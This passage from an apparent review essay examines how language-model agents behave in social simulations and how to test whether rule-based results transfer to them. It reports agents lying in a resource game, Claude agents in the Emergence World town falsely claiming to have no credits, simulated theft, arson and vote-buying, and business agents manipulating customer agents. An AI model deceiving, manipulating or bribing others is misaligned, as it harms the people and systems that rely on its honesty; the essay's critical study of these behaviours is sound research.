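Scores ran from 0, the worst possible result in a scenario, to 1, the best. The average was 0.426, although agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario. Most agents did no better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent", and only five did significantly better. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill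 at persuasion.

The organisers chose scenarios in which an agent does well only if it finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain. The scores measure how well agents cooperate when cooperation benefits them, but can't show whether they would still cooperate if defecting would benefit them more. A low score could also reflect either selfishness or confusion. Smith and colleagues found both, and the model sometimes produced nothing relevant. Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the new ones, which suggests that they had fitted their agents too closely to the examples. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so the average score is a poor guide to current models. Anyone who tunes an agent in one simulation and uses it elsewhere could see a similar drop in performance.

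### A game with and without language

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* offers a better chance to separate the effect of language from that of the rules, because it runs rule-based agents in the same game as language model agents. Twenty agents, each linked to about five neighbours, play for up to 40 turns. Each agent starts with five units of polluting industry, ten of clean industry and five of military force. An agent can build more, convert polluting industry into clean industry, or attack a neighbour. If an agent with eight units of force attacks one with five, both lose five, and the attacker can then take up to three units of industry.

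All the agents depend on one natural stock. Each turn, it falls by one unit for every unit of polluting industry and for every unit of force an agent holds beyond its clean industry. If it reaches zero, everyone loses. GPT-5-mini played the language model agents. Their prompts deliberately included the false claim that clean industry could restore the stock, when in fact nothing can.

With the starting holdings, the population uses 100 units per turn. At that rate, a stock of 10,000 units would still have 6,000 left after 40 turns, while a stock of 2,000 would run out after 20. In one experiment, every run that began with 10,000 units ended with several survivors, and every run that began with 2,000 ended in collapse, whether or not the prompts revealed how much was left. The starting stock therefore affected the final state far more than that information did.

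The rules allowed the agents to avoid the collapses by converting their polluting industry early on. The false belief that they could repair the damage later may have discouraged them from doing so. Every version of the experiment included the falsehood, so its effect is unknown.

Revealing the stock did change the path. With 10,000 units at the start, informed groups kept 57% of the stock and uninformed groups kept 73%, probably because the informed agents could see that it was in no danger. (The paper's abstract describes the opposite effect.)

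In some versions, agents could also announce whom they would attack next. When this was the only addition, groups kept 40% of the stock instead of 26%, but the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 26%. The number of attacks hardly changed. Groups may have kept more of the stock partly because battles destroy military units that could otherwise have used it up.

### How many of the lies were lies?

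The researchers counted an announcement as a lie if it didn't match the agent's next action. By this measure, 44% of announcements were lies even when the prompt didn't permit lying, and 65% were lies when it did. The most treacherous kind, promising peace and then attacking, made up at most about 2%. Most lies were threats the agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target from the one it had named.

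The 44% probably overstates deception, because an agent may announce a target honestly and then change its mind, for example if the target arms itself or an easier one appears. The paper's rule-based agents pick a target and then attack it with a fixed probability. If that probability were 70% and they always announced their targets honestly, at least 30% of their announcements would still count as lies. These agents didn't make announcements, so the study has no baseline for how often honest announcements would count as lies.

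The rise from 44% to 65% when agents were permitted to lie is better evidence that language added something. The permission changed neither the payoffs nor the available actions, so it could not have affected a rule-based agent. Most of the rise came from attacks on a target other than the one announced, which doubled from 17% to 34% of announcements. This doesn't show that the agents planned to deceive, since they may have taken the permission as a hint about how to play.

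The researchers then looked for rule-based populations that behaved like the language model ones. They sampled many sets of preferences at random and kept the 1% whose resources and attack rates matched best. These runs reproduced the broad trends but not the effects of changing the prompt. A close match is also weaker evidence when it is the best of many attempts. Preferences chosen this way can describe a past run, but the study gives no reason to expect that they would predict the effect of a new prompt.

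Results transferred better in an earlier version of the game, in which clean industry really could restore the stock. Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues ran this version with GPT-4o-mini in *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*. As in older rule-based versions, agents with more information were more likely to survive. When the prompts suggested no strategy, the populations that survived could forecast the stock 7.2 turns ahead on average, compared with 3.4 turns for those that died out.

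The prompts could still override this. Several agents survived to the end in 39% of runs when the prompts suggested no strategy, and in all 50 runs when every prompt described a "green" strategy. That strategy was close to a written rule because it included instructions to build only clean industry and very little force, so the second result mainly shows that the model followed instructions.

### The town where agents turned to crime

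Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, a September 2026 news report, describes a simulation by the company Emergence AI. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) give the original account in *Emergence World*. They ran five copies of a town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in all five towns.

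The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and publishing, as well as punching, stealing and arson. Their energy ran down constantly, and they died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which they earned mainly by winning grants from their peers. They could also pass laws, remove an agent or create a new one if 70% voted in favour.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
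|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The crime totals come from the team, as quoted by IFLScience. For the mixed town, the paper's figures for individual agents add up to only 237.

The agents in the Gemini town committed the most crimes and all survived, while those in the GPT-5-mini town committed almost none and all died because they neglected their own survival. These differences are too large to ignore, but they don't fit well with the headline's explanation that the agents turned to crime to survive. Live Science also reports the researchers' view that agents became prone to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. In the Grok town, however, agents threw the first punches within hours, and five had broken the rules by the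 end of the first day.

The prompts are a simpler explanation for part of the crime. Every agent had a need called Influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation, along with hugging and publishing, as ways to restore it, followed by a warning that physical violence was criminal. One agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The arson tool's description reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The town also had a police station, but complaints to it had no effect.

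Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt a smaller version of the town with a newer Grok model to test a rule-enforcement system they had designed. In two of their studies, the agent with the conflict-seeking role committed 86% and 90% of all crimes. But in the original mixed town, Gemini played the same role and committed only three of the 237 crimes, and nobody in the Claude town committed any. Crime seems to have depended on the combination of role and model, which a single rule for all agents would not capture.

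### Did the agents corrupt one another?

Akkil and colleagues' most important conclusion, drawn from the mixed town, is that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it, so testing a model in isolation isn't enough. One Claude agent, Kade, broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home twice. Kade then threatened that agent once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions.

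Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning an agent adopts the norms of those around it. But a tit-for-tat agent would behave the same way without any change in its norms, and nobody in the all-Claude town gave Kade anything to retaliate for. The practical warning still holds, since a peaceful test among copies doesn't reveal how an agent reacts to provocation, but a scripted model from 1980 was enough to show that.

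The evidence of drift in the other direction has a different weakness. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and only 0.4% in the mixed one, and Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to better-behaved neighbours. But Grok played all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one, and those three didn't include the conflict-seeking role. A fair comparison would cover the same three roles in both towns.

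### Dishonesty in the peaceful town

The Claude town had no crime but the most confirmed lies. Its agents told others that they had no credits left and would soon shut down, while the town's ledger showed that they still had some. These lies are a better example than the violence of what open-ended simulation can reveal. The designers had supplied a tool for every crime, and a scripted model could have included the same actions, but there was no tool for begging under false pretences, and a count of crimes would have missed it.

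Akkil and colleagues reached the figure of 18 by counting a plea once for every agent that received it. All 29 messages flagged in this town came from about six episodes, and the researchers excluded 11 of them because the agents sending them were spreading false claims as part of a declared experiment. A language model did the initial flagging, and in the mixed town only 12 of its 28 flags were confirmed against the records. Lies that left no trace in the records couldn't be confirmed, so the true totals may be higher.

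The agents' offers also did not reliably predict what they did. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the records show only two completed trades across all five towns and no completed bribes. A study of the agents' messages would therefore have found far more corruption than a study of their payments.

Agents made little use of their freedom to invent new actions. They could write new tools and add them to the town by vote, but in 15 days the five towns added only two, which agents used nine times in total. Most of the novelty was in what agents told one another.

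### Markets closer to real use

Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise two other projects that are closer to the work companies want agents to do. One of them, Magentic Marketplace (2025), simulates a market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, and the business agents could manipulate the customer agents. A rule-based customer that compares prices and quality can't be talked into a bad purchase, so a market model made of such customers would miss this risk.

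In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real goods on behalf of 69 employees for a week and closed 186 deals. People whose agents ran on stronger models got better results, and those with weaker agents didn't notice. Project Swap, a more controlled follow-up, found that the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did.

These results fit the older finding that some market outcomes depend on how intelligent the traders are. The older models don't include a person who has handed the bargaining to an agent and can't tell that it did badly. But Project Deal was a small test among one company's employees, and all the agents ran on that company's models.

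### What one run can establish

A single run is enough to prove that something can happen. For example, one confirmed false plea shows that an agent can lie for money without being told to. Measuring how often this happens takes many runs, and finding out why also requires changing one condition at a time.

Emergence World falls short on both counts. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the general pattern was stable, but they give figures for only one run of each. In one set of five runs by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, all with the same rules, the number of crimes ranged from 2 to 123. With that much variation, reliably detecting the effect of a policy that halved crime would take dozens of runs with and without it.

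A rule-based model can produce those runs with little computation once the modeller knows what to include. The modeller could add the false plea to a simple sharing economy, vary how often agents lie, and find the point at which giving to strangers stops being worthwhile. Without the simulated town, the modeller might never have thought to include the lie. The rule-based economy would not show how often a particular language model lies, or whether it would stop if other agents began checking its claims.

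## How can one test whether a particular result transfers?

The most direct test is to run both kinds of agent in the same setting and change the incentive that the result is about. Researchers need to decide beforehand which outcomes would count against transfer, because almost any two simulations agree on something. The hardest part is finding out why the agents behave as they do, which requires changing the supposed cause.

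### A procedure and an invented example

Suppose firms report their own emissions to a regulator. (This example and its numbers are invented.) A firm gains 4 by cheating. If it cheats and is audited, it keeps the gain but pays a fine of 10. If the chance of an audit is p, cheating gains the firm 4 - 10p on average, which is zero when p is 0.4. Rule-based firms that maximise their expected payoff therefore cheat when p is below 0.4 and stop when it is above. The firms now leave their reports to language model agents, and the regulator wants to know whether this result still holds.

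1. State the claim and its level. "Cheating falls as audits become more likely" is a claim about the response. "Cheating stops at 0.4" is a more precise claim that can fail while the first one holds. "Firms stop because the expected fine exceeds the gain" is a claim about the mechanism.
2. Build a matched comparison. Both kinds of firm get the same gain, fine, audit chance and choice of actions. If the prompt mentions last year's audits, the rule-based firms need that information too.
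3. Measure how much the rule-based model varies from run to run. If its firms choose wrongly 5% of the time, the cheating rate in a run of 100 decisions typically varies by about two percentage points. A gap of that size between the two kinds of firm could easily be chance.
4. Vary the incentive over a range, with several audit chances on both sides of 0.4.
5. Repeat the test with other language models, other wordings of the prompt and populations that mix both kinds of firm. Mixing matters most if firms can see and copy one another's conduct.
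6. Change the supposed cause, which here means changing the fine as well as the audit chance.
7. Before the first run, write down what would count as failure. Here, the response fails if cheating is not at least 20 points lower at an audit chance of 0.9 than at 0.1. The threshold fails if language model firms cheat over 10 points more often than rule-based firms at 0.5.

The table shows invented cheating rates for one language model.

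| Audit chance | Rule-based firms | Language model firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 6% |

The response to audits transfers, because cheating falls with each increase in the audit chance, by 66 points overall. But the threshold does not transfer, since a regulator who relied on the old result and set the audit chance at 0.5 would still get false reports from half the firms.

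The regulator could rely on more audits to reduce cheating by these agents, and could use the measured rates to decide where extra audits are worth paying for. Raising the audit probability from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers cheating by only 8 points, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers it by 29. The formula 4 - 10p would not help with that decision and might mislead the regulator about fines, because it implies that doubling the fine makes up for halving the number of audits.

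Step 6 tests this. A fine of 20 with an audit chance of 0.35 has the same expected value as a fine of 10 with an audit chance of 0.7. Agents that weigh the expected fine should cheat about 22% of the time in both cases, so the regulator could save money by auditing less and fining more. Agents that respond only to the audit chance should cheat about 61% of the time at 0.35, whatever the fine, so heavier fines would not reduce their cheating.

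### When is a match close enough?

Finding no significant difference in an ordinary statistical test is weak evidence of a match, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. An equivalence test is better. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) used one to check whether their software reproduced earlier results with language model agents. They chose a margin for each of three tasks and collected 30 samples per task. They counted a match only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within the margin.

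With a margin of 10 points in the audit example, an interval from -3 to +6 would count as a match and one from +38 to +54 would count as a failure. An interval from -5 to +25 would be inconclusive, and the researcher would need more runs. The analysis should treat each run, rather than each decision, as one observation. If firms copy one another, 100 decisions from one run contain much less information than 100 independent decisions.

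A claim about the path a simulation takes needs a separate measure. Zhang and colleagues use quantities that change when the same steps happen in a different order. The number of years until cheating halves would work, but the average cheating rate over a run would not, because it stays the same when the years are shuffled.

Testing the agents individually first, as Blando and colleagues did before their Schelling simulation, also helps keep simple errors from being mistaken for social behaviour. In the audit example, one could ask each model which choice pays more on average at each audit probability. If a model gets this wrong, poor arithmetic could explain its cheating.

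### Which variations matter?

Varying everything that might matter takes many runs. Five audit probabilities, four models, five wordings and 30 runs of each combination already come to 3,000. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, propose matching the effort to the claim. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, a claim about causes needs more, and advice on policy needs the most. They also want general claims about language model agents to rest on several models, since the same change of layout can transform one model's behaviour and barely affect another's.

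One paper distinguishes changes to the situation from changes to how the prompt presents it. In its simulated social network, 46% of interactions were between agents with similar opinions when the starting network was only slightly sorted by opinion, and 54% were when it was somewhat more sorted. The starting network is part of the situation, so this difference limits the conditions under which a claim about echo chambers holds. If the result had changed because a persona was rewritten as a bulleted list, it would have depended on the implementation.

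In the audit example, cheating might fall with every wording, but the switch might come at 0.4 with one wording and at 0.7 with another. The fall in cheating would then be robust, while the threshold would depend on the implementation.

### Testing the supposed cause

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (September 2026) describes a method called RePair for testing whether a behavioural rule has the predicted effect on a group. The researchers add the rule to every agent's profile as one sentence. They compare each run with a baseline that has the same model, profiles, starting conditions and background wording but lacks the sentence. The estimated effect is

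effect = average of s × (outcome with the rule - outcome without it)

Here, s is +1 if the rule should raise the outcome and -1 if it should lower it, so a positive effect always means the prediction was right. The researchers define control power as the effect divided by its standard deviation across configurations, where each configuration combines a model with a set of wordings. Control power is high when a rule works consistently.

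One experiment simulated a block of 32 homes for ten years. With no added rule, 5.8% of white households and 3.4% of Black households left each half-year, a gap of 2.4 points. Adding a one-sentence rule expressing prejudice against the other group widened the gap by 4.3 points, and adding one about not wanting to be in the minority widened it by 3.6 points. The second rule had higher control power (1.30 against 1.09) because its effect varied less between configurations.

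Another experiment was a public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. It used 268 configurations across four models. With no added rule, players contributed something in 84.8% of their decisions. The table shows how much each rule changed that share.

| Rule added to every profile | Predicted change | Measured change | Control power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give what you expect others to give | Up | +12.0 points | 0.59 |
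| Dislike ending up with less than others | Up | +0.4 points | 0.01 |
| Be willing to pay to make a point | Up | -2.7 points | -0.11 |
| Take the option that leaves you most credits | Down | -78.6 points | 2.90 |
| You will not meet these people again | Down | -11.5 points | 0.38 |

The third rule changed behaviour without having the predicted effect. Punishments rose from 6.7 to 22.3 per run, yet players contributed slightly less often. (The average amount they gave did rise, by 1.45 credits out of 20, so the conclusion depends on how one measures cooperation.)

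The researchers then drew many smaller samples from their data to see how much data the conclusions needed. Eight configurations were always enough to identify the rule with the highest control power. With 40 configurations, only 80% of samples matched the full data on all five conclusions about whether a rule worked as predicted.

More data didn't remove the sensitivity to wording. Each rule had 26 versions meant to be equivalent, and half of those about disliking inequality moved contributions in the opposite direction from the prediction. Position also mattered, as moving the sentence about matching others from the end of the profile to near the beginning reduced its effect from 12.0 points to about 4. For some of these rules, the conclusion of a test with one sentence in one place could therefore have depended on which wording and position were chosen.

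Across four simulated settings, 12 of the 23 rules had a clear effect in the predicted direction. But a correct prediction can still have the wrong explanation. In one setting, players moved between groups, and a rule about copying the people around them raised contributions by 1.76 credits on average. Most of that rise appeared in the first round, before anyone had seen what others gave, so copying can't have caused that part.

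RePair shows the effect of putting a rule in the prompt. It doesn't show that agents already follow the rule without being told to, and the very large effect of telling players to take the most credits is partly obedience. The researchers also chose prompts that let the outcome vary, dropping an instruction to maximise earnings because it left contributions near zero. That makes sense for comparing causes, but a test of transfer should use the prompts that agents will have in practice, even if their behaviour then doesn't change at all.

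Researchers can also change an agent's written reasoning, as in the pricing experiment that planted worries about price wars, or try to adjust a tendency by degrees. Personas are an unreliable way to adjust a tendency. Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *CoBRA*, gave four models a classic test in which people's choices depend on whether the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost. They expected the description to affect an agent with an economist's persona less than one with a shopkeeper's, and expected the shopkeeper to respond more like an agent with no persona than the economist did. Only one model met both expectations.

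Their software instead measures an agent's bias with experiments like this one and adjusts the agent until the bias reaches a chosen level. In a simulated social network, agents set to follow the crowd more strongly were more affected by the mood of the posts they saw. A graded effect like this is better evidence of a cause than a single comparison, but it is not surprising here because following the crowd and adopting its mood are so similar.

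### Changing one component at a time

A language model agent's behaviour may come from the model or from the software around it. Kuroki and colleagues divide an agent into the language model, a configuration (the agent's persona and standing instructions), memory and tools, so that researchers can change one part and keep the rest the same.

In the first experiment, agents designed for one task were tried on another, all using GPT-4o. In an auction, an agent with no added components scored 38% below the agent designed for that task. An agent with memory scored 8% below it, and one with all the components scored 1% below. Memory seems to matter most, but the agents came from different tasks, so the design of their memories may also have differed.

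The content of an agent's memory can matter as much as whether it has one. Agents that had spent time in a simulated social network later showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards and for their own group. Agents from a simulated economy became more attached to what they owned and less averse to losses. A transfer result obtained with new agents may therefore not hold for agents that have been in use for months.

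In the largest study, Kuroki and colleagues simulated five days of trading around the American tariff announcement of April 2025. They added components one at a time and ran each version five times. The table shows the number of buy orders per sell order.

| What the agents had | Chemical company | Technology company |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Plus a headline about the tariffs | 0.51 | 0.45 |
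| Plus a memory of research on tariffs | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Plus daily news | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The headline made agents much more eager to sell. The research summary softened that reaction, although it reported that tariff announcements had lowered share prices. With daily news, the agents sold the chemical company more heavily than the technology company. Real share prices followed a similar pattern. Shares in three comparable chemical companies fell by 16% to 21%, while shares in three technology companies fell by 7% to 16%.

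The step-by-step design made it possible to see that the headline and the research had opposite effects. But the study ran only four of the eight possible combinations of the three additions, so it can't show what effect daily news would have had without the research summary. Each step also added a component together with particular content, so a different summary in the same memory might have increased selling.

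In the audit example, the test would remove the agents' memory of past fines, which a rule-based firm doesn't need if it knows the chance of an audit. If language model firms cheated more without that memory, their honesty would depend partly on experience, and announcing a higher audit chance would achieve less than carrying out the audits.

### Is a rule-based model a good enough reference?

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language model agents to simulate human social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable, and 22 used it as their only main method. Most relied on a single run. None varied its settings enough to show which ones the result depended on.

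One standard is operational validity, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose across the conditions where people will use it. Many studies check the wrong thing by this standard. For example, a simulation meant to test how a recommendation algorithm affects social media users should reproduce when and how users react to one another, but researchers have often checked instead whether the agents' posts read like real ones.

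Larooij and Törnberg think that rule-based models were already hard to validate and that language models make the problem worse. A simple rule-based model can at least work as a thought experiment. Schelling's model is useful because its logic is clear enough to apply to things as different as neighbourhoods and the separation of oil from water. A language model is too complex for that and hard to calibrate against real people. In the published version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), they conclude that simulations using language models have neither the simplicity of formal models nor the empirical support of data-driven ones.

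They searched for studies in March 2025, and many of the matched comparisons with repeated runs are more recent, so practice has probably improved. In reply to the central argument, Zhang and colleagues argue that classic rule-based models are a natural reference for language model agents because their behaviour is known and reproducible. Zhang and colleagues' consistency score, for example, compares each language model's runs with the rule's own variation.

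Larooij and Törnberg object that this kind of comparison only moves the problem of validation to the older model. The objection is right when the agents stand in for people. They note that researchers could almost never replicate early agent-based models, and that some findings came from software bugs. A simulation could therefore agree with such a model even though both are wrong.

The objection is much weaker when the language model agents are themselves the subject. Researchers then need to test whether the agents do what the rule predicts, and the rule doesn't have to describe people. They can also check the simulation against actual use more easily, because the same model can run in both, but they still have to reproduce the real prompts, tools and stakes.

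Even then, researchers have to fix the reference in advance. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* acknowledges that its rule-based agents' numerical preferences had no direct equivalent in the language model agents' prompts. Researchers who adjust such values after seeing the language model's results can make the rule fit almost any outcome. They can avoid this by choosing the values on one set of runs and testing them on another.

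A rule-based reference also can't show behaviour that its designer left out, such as the false pleas for money in the simulated town. When language model agents match a famous reference, the match may come from their training data, as Barrie and Törnberg warned about the naming game.

The most serious limit is that matching known results does not show what a new policy would do. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, quote an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can reproduce a person's skill at multiplication, but most people don't multiply that way. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model which only reproduces a pattern can make useful predictions where researchers can check them against outcomes, but gives no basis for judging an untried intervention. Language model agents can also reproduce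 a pattern without the behavior behind it, as in the network experiment, where group cooperation looked human but individual choices did not. In the audit example, the regulator could not learn what a fine of 20 would do even from a perfect match at all five audit chances with a fine of 10.
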